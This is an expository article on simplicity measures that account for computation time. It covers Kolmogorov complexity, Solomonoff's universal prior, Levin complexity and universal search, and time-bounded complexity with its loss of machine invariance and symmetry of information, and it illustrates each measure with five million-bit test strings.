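# Simplicity measures that count computation time: Levin complexity, speed priors and logical depth

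## Program length as a measure of simplicity, and what it leaves out

Algorithmic information theory measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached this idea independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces Solomonoff's version to work on induction, Kolmogorov's to information and Chaitin's to randomness. The idea makes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, precise enough to prove theorems about. Each hypothesis is represented as a program that generates the observations, and shorter programs start with more credence.

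Program length ignores running time, so a program that finishes in a microsecond and one that runs for billions of years rank equally if they have the same length. Since the 1970s researchers have proposed several ways to account for running time. Some add a time penalty to the length, some set a time limit, and some treat running time as a separate property of the object. Whether any of these improves on plain program length depends on whether the goal is to guide inference, describe the physical world or explain what trained neural networks learn.

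### Universal machines and shortest programs

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite list of rules. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other. Its input is a description of some machine T followed by an input for T, and it simulates T step by step on that input. A laptop with a Python interpreter is universal in the same sense, apart from its finite memory. A program here is a string of bits on the universal machine's input tape.

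Fix one universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Bédard illustrates the definition with the first ten billion decimal digits of pi. The ten digits appear about equally often, so a code that exploits digit frequencies saves nothing and needs more than 33 billion bits. A sender who can transmit a program needs to send only a formula for pi and an instruction to stop after ten billion digits.

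K depends on the choice of U, but replacing U with another universal machine V changes it by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. This theorem is called machine invariance. The proof is to put an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of V's shortest program for x, which gives a program for U that is longer by exactly the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The theorem requires machines that accept programs without lengthening them. Bédard describes a universal machine that accepts its input only in unary, with the number q written as q ones. This machine can still compute everything that other universal machines can, but its programs are exponentially longer, so the theorem fails for it.

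The constant may be large. Kolmogorov introduced his version of the measure in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968; Russian original 1965), where he guessed that the complexities given by reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, but it matters a great deal for a string with a K of 200 bits.

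No program can compute K. Trying every program in order of length until one prints x fails because some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. No other method works either. If a program of 10,000 bits computed K, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million. The extra length would be a little fixed code for the loop and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits in a code that marks its own end. So a program of not much more than 10,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. K(x) can still be approximated from above by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has.

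### From shortest programs to predictions

Solomonoff wanted a rule for predicting the next item in a sequence. Imagine feeding U an endless supply of coin flips as its program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. Since a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L,

M(x) = sum of 2^-L, over all programs of length L whose output starts with x

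Two conditions keep the sum finite and meaningful. First, the machine writes its output in one direction and cannot edit it afterwards, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives as the defining feature of a "monotone" machine. Second, a program counts only up to the last bit that U had read when it finished writing x. Otherwise every program would reappear in the sum followed by each possible string of unread bits. Under these conditions, no program in the sum is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most one by Kraft's inequality, a classical result on codes.

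Every program that fits the data contributes to M(x), but the shortest contribute most, so M(x) is roughly 2^-K(x), as Hutter (2003) notes in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*. After the data x, the conditional probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, a 20-bit program that prints 0 next and a 30-bit program that prints 1. Their weights are 2^-20 and 2^-30, so the prior favours 0 by 1,024 to 1. If a 1 then appears, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the remaining weight. The probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one because some programs print x and then nothing more, as Hutter (1999) explains in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, and their weight counts towards neither bit.

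The main argument for M is that it predicts well. If a program of L bits prints an infinite sequence, that program alone keeps M at 2^-L or higher on every initial stretch of the sequence. M of an initial stretch is also the product of the probabilities that M assigned to each correct bit in turn. Because this product never falls below 2^-L, the shortfalls of those probabilities from 1 add up to at most L times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69L, over the whole sequence. For a 100-bit program, the total is less than 70. Since the total is finite, M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1, and quickly if the sequence is simple, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) show in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

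This argument does not take the program's running time into account. A 100-bit program gets a weight of 2^-100 whether it finishes at once or takes 2^60 steps to print its output, which is more than 36 years at a billion steps per second. The guarantee holds equally in both cases, and this is possible only because M is not computable. In the conclusion of his paper, Kolmogorov had already observed that short programs sometimes rebuild an object only through computations "of a thoroughly unreal duration", and he planned to study a version with a time limit.

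### Five test strings

Five strings, each a million bits long, make the omission concrete.

A program that prints a string of one million zeros needs a loop and the number one million, so it is well under 100 bits long on a machine with a compact instruction set.

If a string comes from a million flips of a fair coin, we can determine its K, the length of the shortest program that prints it, almost exactly by counting programs. Fewer than 2^999,980 programs are shorter than 999,980 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a million of the possible strings have a K below 999,980. The shortest program is therefore almost certainly little more than an instruction to print the string, followed by the string itself.

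The binary digits of pi look statistically like coin flips, yet a program of a few hundred bits can compute them. Such programs can differ enormously in running time. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...) has a very short formula, but its error shrinks only in proportion to the number of terms, so a million correct bits would take about 2^1,000,000 terms. The series that Srinivasa Ramanujan found and the Chudnovsky brothers improved has a longer formula but yields about 47 bits per term, so about 21,000 terms are enough. K measures only program length, so if the slow program is shorter by a single bit, K is the length of the slow one.

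The fourth string is the output of a cryptographic generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long, random-looking stream. With a 128-bit seed and a compact standard cipher, the program is perhaps one or two thousand bits long and runs in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the seed from the million bits of output; trying every seed would take up to 2^128 attempts. No known feasible test can distinguish the string from coin flips, although its K is hundreds of times smaller than its length.

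The last string comes from Rule 30, a cellular automaton that the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has studied since the 1980s. The rule turns each row of black and white cells into the next. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and the cell, its right neighbour or both are black. The string is the centre column of the pattern that grows from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and it begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. According to the reference site MathWorld, early versions of the program Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate random integers. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports 500,768 ones in the first million bits. A million fair coin tosses would be at least that far from an even split about one time in eight.

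Eight bits specify the rule, and the rest of the program is a loop, so K is probably no more than two or three hundred bits. However, finding the nth bit by running the automaton takes on the order of n^2 cell updates, or about 10^12 for a million bits. Wolfram has offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth bit requires at least on the order of n steps. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, still treats the question as open and remarks that any method faster than n^2 would already be of interest.

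| String (one million bits) | Rough K, in bits | Rough work for a practical program |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | under 100 | 10^6 steps |
| Rule 30, centre column | 100 to 300 | 10^12 cell updates |
| Binary digits of pi | 200 to 500 | 10^10 bit operations, fewer with fast multiplication |
| Cryptographic generator, 128-bit seed | 1,000 to 2,000 | 10^8 bit operations |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 10^6 steps, to copy the string |

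For every string except the coin flips, the estimate of K is an upper bound taken from a program that one could write down, and a different machine would shift it. Even so, all the strings but the coin flips fall within the bottom 0.2 per cent of a scale that runs to a million bits. Differences of a few hundred bits matter in M, where each extra bit halves the weight, but they are also about the size of the disagreement that Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines. One therefore could not safely use K alone to decide whether pi or Rule 30 is simpler. The work needed to produce these four strings, however, varies by a factor of a million. Measures such as logical depth, which is the running time of a string's shortest or nearly shortest programs, are meant to capture such differences.

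### Three reasons for counting time

People who want running time to count have different things in mind, and the arguments are easy to run together.

One reason to count computation time is that if some machine or physical process generates what we observe, it presumably has limited resources. Data that take a long time to compute should then be rarer than quickly computed data with equally short descriptions. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) argues along these lines. If the argument is right, a slow hypothesis is less likely to be true than a fast one of the same length, and even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power should take that into account.

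A different reason to penalize slow programs is that the reasoner has limited computing time. Nobody can compute M, so anyone who wants actual predictions has to use a prior that takes less computation, and slow programs are the natural ones to drop. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study priors that give low probability to strings that no efficient program can produce. Their own version is computable, unlike M, but the time it needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the data, which makes it hopeless in practice for a million bits. A limited budget is also no evidence against a slow hypothesis, which may well be true even if the reasoner cannot wait for its predictions.

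The learning method may also be able to reach only fast hypotheses. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic each time it runs, so any rule it learns must fit within that amount. This preference for speed is a property of the learner, regardless of whether it is wise or what the world is like.

The Rule 30 string shows how differently a preference for fast processes and a limit on computation can affect what an observer concludes and predicts. Suppose an observer has seen the first half million bits and is comparing Rule 30 with coin flips as explanations. Believing that the world favours fast processes barely changes the conclusion, because dividing Rule 30's weight by the number of steps it takes removes only about 40 of the roughly half a million bits of evidence in its favour. An observer with only pencil and paper should reach the same conclusion if someone else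 has checked the fit, but could not work out the next bit. Unless Rule 30 has a shortcut, a network that performs far fewer operations per prediction than the automaton needs could not express the hypothesis, and would keep predicting each bit at close to even odds.

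## Levin complexity and universal search

The simplest way to make running time count is to add its logarithm to the program's length. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov in Moscow, arrived at this measure while studying how to search for solutions to problems. The Levin complexity of a string x, written Kt(x), is

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2 t : U(p) prints x within t steps }

Kt(x) is the lowest value, over all programs that print x, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For a 100-bit program that runs for 2^60 steps, this sum is 160. For a 120-bit program that prints the same string in 2^20 steps, it is 140. If these are the only two candidates, K is 100, from the first program, and Kt is 140, from the second.

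Kt includes the logarithm of the running time because of how the work of a search grows. Someone who knows nothing about the right program has to try every program of a given length. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs and so doubles the work, as does running every program for twice as long. Trying all 2^L programs of L bits for t steps each takes 2^L × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is L + log2 t, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the work that a blind search needs.

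### Universal search in phases

Levin's search method applies to problems in which an answer is easy to check but may be hard to find. Given a function f that is quick to compute and a target x, the task is to find a w such that f(w) = x. For example, w might be the factors of a large number, a proof of a theorem, or a way to colour a graph's vertices with three colours so that no two neighbours match.

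Levin published the method in 1973. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls that Kolmogorov found the method's optimality too abstract and cared more about another result in the 1973 paper, a way to translate every search problem into a problem about tiles. Levin was in trouble with the Communist authorities, and friends urged him to publish while he still could.

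The search runs in phases. In phase i, the searcher runs every program p of at most i bits from its beginning for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits, and checks its output. In phase 10, for example, a 10-bit program runs for one step and a 3-bit program runs for 128. If no output passes the check, the next phase doubles the number of steps for each of these programs and adds the programs of i+1 bits.

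A program of L bits that needs t steps, including the check, finishes in the first phase whose number i is at least L + log2 t. Filan and colleagues show that a program finishes within phase i exactly when its Kt value is at most i, so the search finds solutions in order of Kt value, apart from rounding. Schmidhuber built his speed prior S_Fast from the same phases.

No program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the fractions 2^−|p| add up to at most one. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and all phases up to and including i together take fewer than 2^(i+1). The search succeeds in a phase numbered less than L + log2 t + 1, so it finishes within 4 × 2^L × t steps, plus the overhead of switching between programs.

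Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is just under 10, so the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is just under 30. It gets 512 steps in phase 29, which is too few, and finishes in phase 30, when it gets 1,024. The thirty phases together take at most 2^31 steps, or about two seconds at a billion steps per second. If the program instead has 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and still needs 1,000 steps, it finishes in phase 70. The search may then take 2^71 steps, or about 75,000 years at the same speed.

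### What the optimality claim hides

If a program p solves every instance of a search problem, universal search solves each instance within about 2^|p| times the time needed to run p and check its answer. The length of p does not grow with the instance, so no algorithm can beat universal search by more than a constant factor, even if nobody knows p. For example, if some algorithm finds three-colourings in polynomial time, universal search also finds a three-colouring in polynomial time for every graph that has one.

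The difficulty with universal search is the constant factor, which is 2^1,000, or roughly 10^301, for a program of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of code). The theorem describes how running time grows with the size of the instance, but doesn't guarantee that the search will finish within a human lifetime. Levin points out that each bit wasted on the universal machine's clumsy syntax doubles the time, so the choice of programming language matters enormously in practice.

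Nobody knows how small the constant factor could be made. Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, poses the open problem of whether some search method could keep it below a fixed number such as 10 for all sufficiently large instances, whatever the competing algorithm. In the later article he guesses that the factor need not be enormous, because human brains evolved for jumping in trees and still managed to prove Fermat's last theorem. This is weak evidence, because Levin also describes such proofs as the collective work of many people drawing on a huge number of papers, and a mathematician who builds on that work is hardly searching from scratch.

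Kt can also measure how hard a single problem instance is. Let Kt(w|x) be the smallest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time, over all programs that print w when given x. Universal search lists every w with Kt(w|x) up to k in about 2^k steps, so the lowest Kt(w|x) among the solutions w measures the difficulty of the instance x. For example, it can measure how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's last theorem, as opposed to proofs in general. The easiest proof to find need not be the shortest, since a short proof may take a very long computation to discover.

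*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) illustrates the link between Kt and search with the problem of constructing a prime of exactly n bits without random choices. The fastest algorithm it cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps, and a program containing this algorithm and the number n is only about log n bits long, so some n-bit prime has a Kt of at most slightly more than n/2. Conversely, if n-bit primes with a Kt of n/10 exist, universal search finds one in about 2^(n/10) steps, because testing whether a number is prime is fast. Finding a faster algorithm is therefore equivalent, apart from small terms, to proving that some n-bit prime has a lower Kt.

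### Computing Kt

Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and copies it out gives a first upper bound, c, on Kt(x). A program of length L can improve on this bound only by printing x in fewer than 2^(c−L) steps. Only finitely many programs are shorter than c bits, so a computer can find Kt(x) by running each one up to its step limit and taking the lowest bound found.

The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes Kt as the logarithm of universal search's running time, excluding verification. This brute-force search therefore takes about 2^Kt(x) steps, or around 2^1,000,000 for a million coin flips.

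Researchers expect that no method is much faster in general, but they have not proved it. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a longstanding open problem to show that no polynomial-time algorithm computes Kt. Such an algorithm would, surprisingly, imply that every yes-or-no problem solvable in exponential time has "yes" answers that a computer can check in polynomial time. The paper proves that at least one of two tasks takes more than polynomial time: computing Kt, or approximating a related measure whose programs may flip coins and make lucky guesses. It also proves an exponential lower bound for a version with guesses but no coin flips.

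Counting time also removes one of K's most useful properties. For K, the shortest description of a pair of strings x and y is about as long as the shortest description of x plus the shortest description of y given x, so x contains roughly as much information about y as y does about x. The proof relies on an exhaustive search through programs, and K doesn't count the time this search takes. Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that this symmetry fails for Kt.

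Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) argue in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that a theory of efficient learning needs time-bounded measures, and that Kolmogorov complexity (K) "is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning".

Kt keeps most of K's invariance across machines. Moving from one universal machine to another adds the length of an interpreter, as it does for K, but also slows the program. According to Lu and Oliveira, a well-designed machine slows a program that runs for t steps by a factor on the order of log t. This slowdown adds log log t plus a constant to Kt. For a program that runs for 2^40 steps, log log t is about 5 bits.

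### The five test strings

Adding the logarithm of the work to the earlier estimates of K gives rough values of Kt for the five million-bit strings.

| String (one million bits) | Rough K, in bits | log2 of the work | Rough Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | under 100 | 20 | under 120 |
| Rule 30, centre column | 100 to 300 | 40 | 140 to 340 |
| Binary digits of pi | 200 to 500 | 33 | 235 to 535 |
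| Cryptographic generator, 128-bit seed | 1,000 to 2,000 | 27 | 1,030 to 2,030 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,020 |

The order of the strings does not change. The million-fold spread in work shrinks to 20 bits, which is less than the uncertainty in K for pi or Rule 30. On these examples, Kt is barely better than K at separating strings that took a lot of computation from strings that took little.

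The fast series for pi determines Kt, even if the shortest program for pi uses the slow series. The slow series needs about 2^1,000,000 terms, so its running time alone adds about a million bits, as many as it takes to store the digits directly.

The two measures differ widely for some strings. One example is the first 1,000-bit string, in alphabetical order, whose Kt is at least 1,000. Such a string must exist because there are fewer than 2^1,000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits. A program can find it by computing the Kt of each string in turn. This program needs only an interpreter, a loop and the number 1,000, so the string's K is perhaps a few hundred bits. Its Kt is much larger than its K because every short program for it runs for an extremely long time.

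### Hutter's attempt to move the constant

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the factor 2^|p| with 5. His algorithm takes any program p* that solves the problem, however slowly, as a specification and searches for faster programs that provably do the same thing. Unlike universal search, it is useful even when checking an answer takes as long as finding one, as can happen with matrix multiplication.

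The algorithm splits the computer's time between three processes. The first gets 10 per cent and goes through all proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program p agrees with p* on every input and finishes within a stated time bound. The second gets another 10 per cent and computes those bounds for the input x. The third gets the remaining 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest bound found so far, first for one step, then two, four, eight and so on, restarting each time so that a faster program can take over. This doubling multiplies the running time by at most 4, which becomes 5 because the process has only 80 per cent of the computer's time.

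For every program p with a provable time bound t_p(x), the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. Hutter's estimates show where the exponential has gone. The number d grows as 2 to the combined length of p and its time bound, while c grows as 2 to the length of the proof. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, c already exceeds 10^300 steps, and a formal proof that a useful program is correct would normally be far longer. The advantage over universal search is that the cost of finding p no longer multiplies the running time on every instance. It is a fixed delay, but the algorithm comes within a factor of about 5 of p only on inputs where p itself would run for at least that long.

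The algorithm is itself a short program, since it consists of p* and some fixed code. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function, judged by how its running time grows, is also among the shortest programs that provably compute it. A longer program can therefore save only a finite number of steps, without improving the rate of growth. The trade-off between length and speed disappears only in the limit of large inputs. It remains for a single string, such as a million bits of pi, because there are no larger inputs for which the fixed delay becomes negligible.

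### Search with learned guesses

Practical systems reduce the constant by favouring some programs over others of the same length. If a searcher assigns each candidate a probability, 1/probability replaces 2^L, so the search takes less time when the right candidate has a high probability. *The New AI* describes an early system that gives no program more running time than its probability times the total search time, and makes code from solved tasks available for later ones. After practising on simpler tasks, the system learned a general solver for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

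Levin Tree Search, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to sequences of moves. A neural network, the policy, assigns a probability to each possible next move. If a position is d moves from the start and the policy gives the path to it probability π, the position's score is (d + 1)/π. The search always expands the position with the lowest score next. The logarithm of the score is log2(1/π) + log2(d + 1), which has the same form as Kt, with log2(1/π) as the length and the number of moves as the time. If a solution takes 20 moves and the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the score is about 173. If the policy instead gives four moves equal probability at every step, the score is about 2.3 × 10^13.

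The cost of a solution is also an upper limit on how many positions the search expands before finding it. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) gives a short proof, similar to the one for the bound on a phase of universal search. The probabilities of separate paths add up to at most one, which limits how many low-cost positions the search can expand. Pendurkar and Sharon used a language model as the policy and reasoning steps as the moves. Under a fixed limit on model queries, the method matched or beat the search methods usually paired with such models on block-stacking, logic and sorting tasks.

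In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that in effect starts a new search from every position it reaches and divides its effort between these searches. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Finding a 60-bit program blindly takes about 2^60 attempts, but finding three 20-bit pieces one after another takes about 3 × 2^20, or three million, if the searcher can recognise each correct piece. The "hybrid" version favours positions that seem close to the goal and positions in small, little-explored regions. The table gives the average number of positions expanded on held-out test puzzles. For comparison, it includes weighted A*, a standard method guided by a learned estimate of the distance to the goal.

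| Puzzle | Levin Tree Search | Hybrid variant | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds, unlock exit) | 195,451 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (gather and combine materials) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to targets) | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 180,381 |

Every method solved all the test puzzles, except that plain Levin Tree Search solved only 10 of 100 on BoulderDash. Tuero and colleagues attribute the poor results to incomplete training, which left methods with nearly uninformed guesses. The guaranteed limit on the number of expansions still holds in such cases, but it is too high to be of much use when the policy gives the solution a tiny probability. On Sokoban, weighted A* expanded fewer positions than either Levin-style method.

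Silva (2026) proves in *The program is still there* a limit on how much such shortcuts can reduce the search. Many program searches use no information about a candidate except its score, which is how much of the target sequence it reproduces. If the score changes only when several choices in the program change together, the number of candidates to test grows exponentially with the number of those choices in the worst case. Under further conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into the search removes at most one bit of searching.

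Silva also built a system that combines searching by score with working out parts of a program directly from the data. It counts a program as found only if the program is shorter than the data and the system correctly predicts terms it has not seen. The system succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61 per cent, but many of these are duplicates, and it succeeded on only 29 per cent of the distinct ones. For the first 500 bits of Rule 30's centre column, Silva reports a program of 74.5 bits in the system's own code. A blind search through 2^74.5 candidates would take more than 800,000 years at a billion per second. Direct inference avoids the exponential search time, but Silva proves that it can miss almost all the sequences that programs of a given structure can produce.

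## Complexity under a fixed time limit, and the loss of machine invariance

Levin complexity (Kt) adds one bit for each doubling of a program's running time, with no upper limit. An older idea is to fix a time limit t in advance and ignore differences in running time below it. The time-limited complexity of x, written K^t(x), is

K^t(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) prints x within t steps }

Despite the similar notation, K^t(x) is a function of the time limit t, while Kt(x) is a single number. As t rises, more programs finish within the limit, so K^t(x) falls or stays level until it reaches K(x). Suppose the only candidates are again a 100-bit program that takes 2^60 steps and a 120-bit program that takes 2^20. Then K^t(x) is infinite for t below 2^20, 120 from 2^20 until t reaches 2^60, and 100 from then on. Kt(x) is the minimum of K^t(x) + log2 t over all t, which here is 140, at t = 2^20.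 Complexity theorists usually let the limit depend on the length n of the string, for example n^3 steps.

Kolmogorov returned to the idea in a talk in 1972 but never published his planned study of time limits. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) suggest two possible reasons in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*. The first is that running times depend on the choice of machine, and there is no single correct choice. The second is that attempts to prove theorems about K^t soon run into the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

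### The curve for the test strings

The output of the cryptographic generator shows how far K^t can fall as the time limit increases. No program can print a million bits in fewer than a million steps. With slightly more time, a program can contain the string and copy it out, so K^t is about 1,000,000. The cipher takes about 100 operations per bit, so with 10^8 steps a program can generate the whole string from the seed, and K^t drops to between 1,000 and 2,000. With a limit in between, such as 10^7 steps, a program can generate 100,000 bits and copy the rest, so K^t is about 900,000. The same reasoning gives rough values for the other strings.

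| String (one million bits) | K^t, limit 10^7 steps | K^t, limit 10^11 steps | K^t, limit 10^13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | under 100 | under 100 | under 100 |
| Binary digits of pi | 970,000 | 200 to 500 | 200 to 500 |
| Cryptographic generator, 128-bit seed | 900,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Rule 30, centre column | 997,000 | 680,000 | 100 to 300 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

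Except for the coin flips, these values are upper bounds from programs one could write down. Nobody has proved that the cipher's output lacks a shorter program at 10^7 steps, and a shortcut for Rule 30 would lower its value at 10^11. Still, the table separates strings that Kt barely distinguishes. Rule 30 takes about a hundred times as much work as pi, and this extra work adds only 7 bits to its Kt. Under a limit of 10^11 steps, the same extra work puts Rule 30 much closer to coin flips than to pi. A limit of 10^13 removes the gap between Rule 30 and pi, so the comparison depends heavily on the chosen limit.

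The limit covers the time to run a program, but not the time to find it. Someone who sees only the cipher's output may have to try up to 2^128 seeds, even though K^t is below 2,000 at 10^8 steps. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that estimating K^t is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs.

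No computable time limit is large enough to make K^t close to K for every string, as Semenov and colleagues show in a short proof. Fewer than 2^n programs are shorter than n bits, so for any computable limit T(n), some n-bit string is not printed by any of them within T(n) steps. A program can find the alphabetically first such string by running every program shorter than n bits for T(n) steps. This program needs only a loop, the code for T and the number n, so the string's K is on the order of log n, while its K^t at the limit T(n) is at least n.

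Leonard Adleman gave a more natural example in 1979, the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1. These few words describe the factor completely, but factoring a 41-digit number took a lot of work at the time. With better algorithms, a laptop now does it in seconds. K^t depends on the best program that exists, whether or not anyone has found it, so we may greatly overestimate the time a short description needs.

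Practical methods of estimating K from above, such as file compressors, give computable upper bounds on K. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) points out that for every such bound, there is a computable time limit t that makes K^t no larger than the bound. One can compute the limit for strings of length n by running all programs in parallel until, for each such string x, a program no longer than the bound for x prints it. The limit is the longest time this takes for any of the strings.

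### Moving between machines

The proof of machine invariance for K takes machine V's shortest program for a string and puts in front of it an interpreter for V that runs on machine U. The same construction can be used for K^t, but U needs several steps to imitate one step of V. If V's program finishes just within t steps, the combined program will take more than t steps on U.

The size of the delay depends on how the machines store data. U has a fixed number of tapes, and V may have more. If U keeps the contents of all V's tapes on a single tape, it may have to cross everything written so far to imitate one step, so that t steps take on the order of t^2. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns found in 1966 that two tapes are enough to do much better. Their method keeps the symbols near each of V's heads close together and moves large blocks of distant symbols only rarely, which brings the average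 cost of a step down to the order of log t. With a constant c that depends on V but not on x or t, this gives

K_U^(c × t × log t)(x) ≤ K_V^t(x) + c

Changing machines shifts both the length and the time limit. Lu and Oliveira call a universal machine "time-optimal" if it satisfies this inequality for every V. *Algorithmic statistics* states a looser version in which an unspecified polynomial replaces c × t × log t.

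The inequality does not limit how much K^t can differ between two machines at the same t. Suppose V runs the cipher ten times as slowly as U, and the limit is 10^8 steps. U can generate the whole string in that time, so its K^t is at most 2,000. V can generate only a tenth of the string, so its K^t is about 900,000. This difference grows as the string and the limit grow together, so no constant bounds it.

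The delay matters much less for Kt, which counts the running time only through its logarithm. The logarithm of c × t × log t is log t + log log t + log c, so the delay adds log log t bits to Kt, plus the constant log c.

This small correction assumes that both machines are well designed. A machine with two tapes can check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome in on the order of n steps, but a machine with one tape needs on the order of n^2. If one machine takes t^k steps to do what another does in t, the logarithm of the running time is multiplied by k. A program that takes 2^40 steps on one machine and 2^80 on another has a time term of 40 bits on the first and 80 bits on the second. Work on Kt often requires only that the universal machine's slowdown be polynomial, as *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) does.

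### What this means for a time-weighted prior

The universal prior M does not depend on running time, and changing the machine changes the probability it gives any string by at most a fixed factor. Two people who start from different machines can therefore disagree by only that factor at the outset, and enough evidence overrides it. If a prior instead gives a program of L bits and t steps the weight 2^-L / t, the possible disagreement grows with the running time, like log t between two well-designed machines and like t if one machine squares the other's running times.

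If two hypotheses have equal length, but one needs 2^20 steps and the other needs 2^60, the prior favours the faster one by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. On a machine that squares all running times, it favours the faster one by 2^80 to 1, even though the hypotheses and the evidence are the same.

This dependence is reasonable if a reasoner penalizes slow programs to save computing time, since the relevant machine is the one that will run them. It is harder to justify if the penalty is meant to reflect which hypotheses are likely to be true, because the reasoner must then explain why it uses one machine's step count rather than another's. The choice of machine may still make little difference in practice. For Rule 30, squaring the running time adds another 40 bits of penalty, which is tiny compared with the half a million bits of evidence.

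Semenov and colleagues describe a way to restore invariance by measuring time very coarsely. Let B(k) be the longest running time of any program of at most k bits that eventually halts. B grows faster than any computable function, so raising k by a few bits increases B(k) by more than enough to offset the slowdown from one machine to another. With B(k) as the time limit, the curves of complexity against k for different machines agree up to small shifts. However, B cannot be computed in general, and its values soon exceed any time limit of practical use.

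### The order of description

For K, describing one string and then a second given the first takes about as many bits as describing them in the opposite order. For n-bit strings, the two totals differ by at most a constant multiple of log n. This chain rule is called symmetry of information.

Under a time limit, the total number of bits needed to describe two strings appears to depend on which is described first. Consider a seed s and the generator's output x on a machine with the cipher built in, under a limit of 2^30 steps, or about a billion. Describing s takes 128 bits, and x then takes almost no further bits, so the total is about 128. In the other order, x also takes about 128 bits, because its best description is the seed. But s must then be described from x alone, without the program that printed x. If a k-bit program could recover s from x within the limit, trying all k-bit programs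 would find s in about 2^(k+30) steps. If no attack on the cipher takes fewer than 2^128 steps, k must be at least 98, and the total is at least 226. Without a time limit, a short program can recover s from x by trying every seed, so the total is about 128 bits in either order.

Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas proved in 1993 that symmetry of information fails under time limits if one-way functions exist. Longpré had already shown that it holds under memory limits, because an exhaustive search can reuse the same memory for each candidate. It also holds on the coarse scale of B(k), up to logarithmic terms, according to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020).

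Nobody has proved without assumptions that symmetry fails for polynomial time limits. Kabanets and Kolokolova (2026), in *Kolmogorov’s Approach to P vs. NP*, trace the idea of trying to Kolmogorov, who suggested in the late 1960s that it could help to settle P versus NP. For two strings, the rule in question says that for some constant c,

K^t(x, y) ≥ K^(t^c)(x) + K^(t^c)(y|x) − O(log t)

The right-hand side has a longer time limit, t^c, to allow for extra computation. If P equals NP, the searches in the classical proof become fast enough for the rule to hold, so disproving the rule would show that P and NP differ.

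Ronneburger proved without any such assumption that symmetry of information fails for Kt, which allows exponentially long computations. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026), in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*, proved the same for rKt, a version of Kt whose programs can use random bits.

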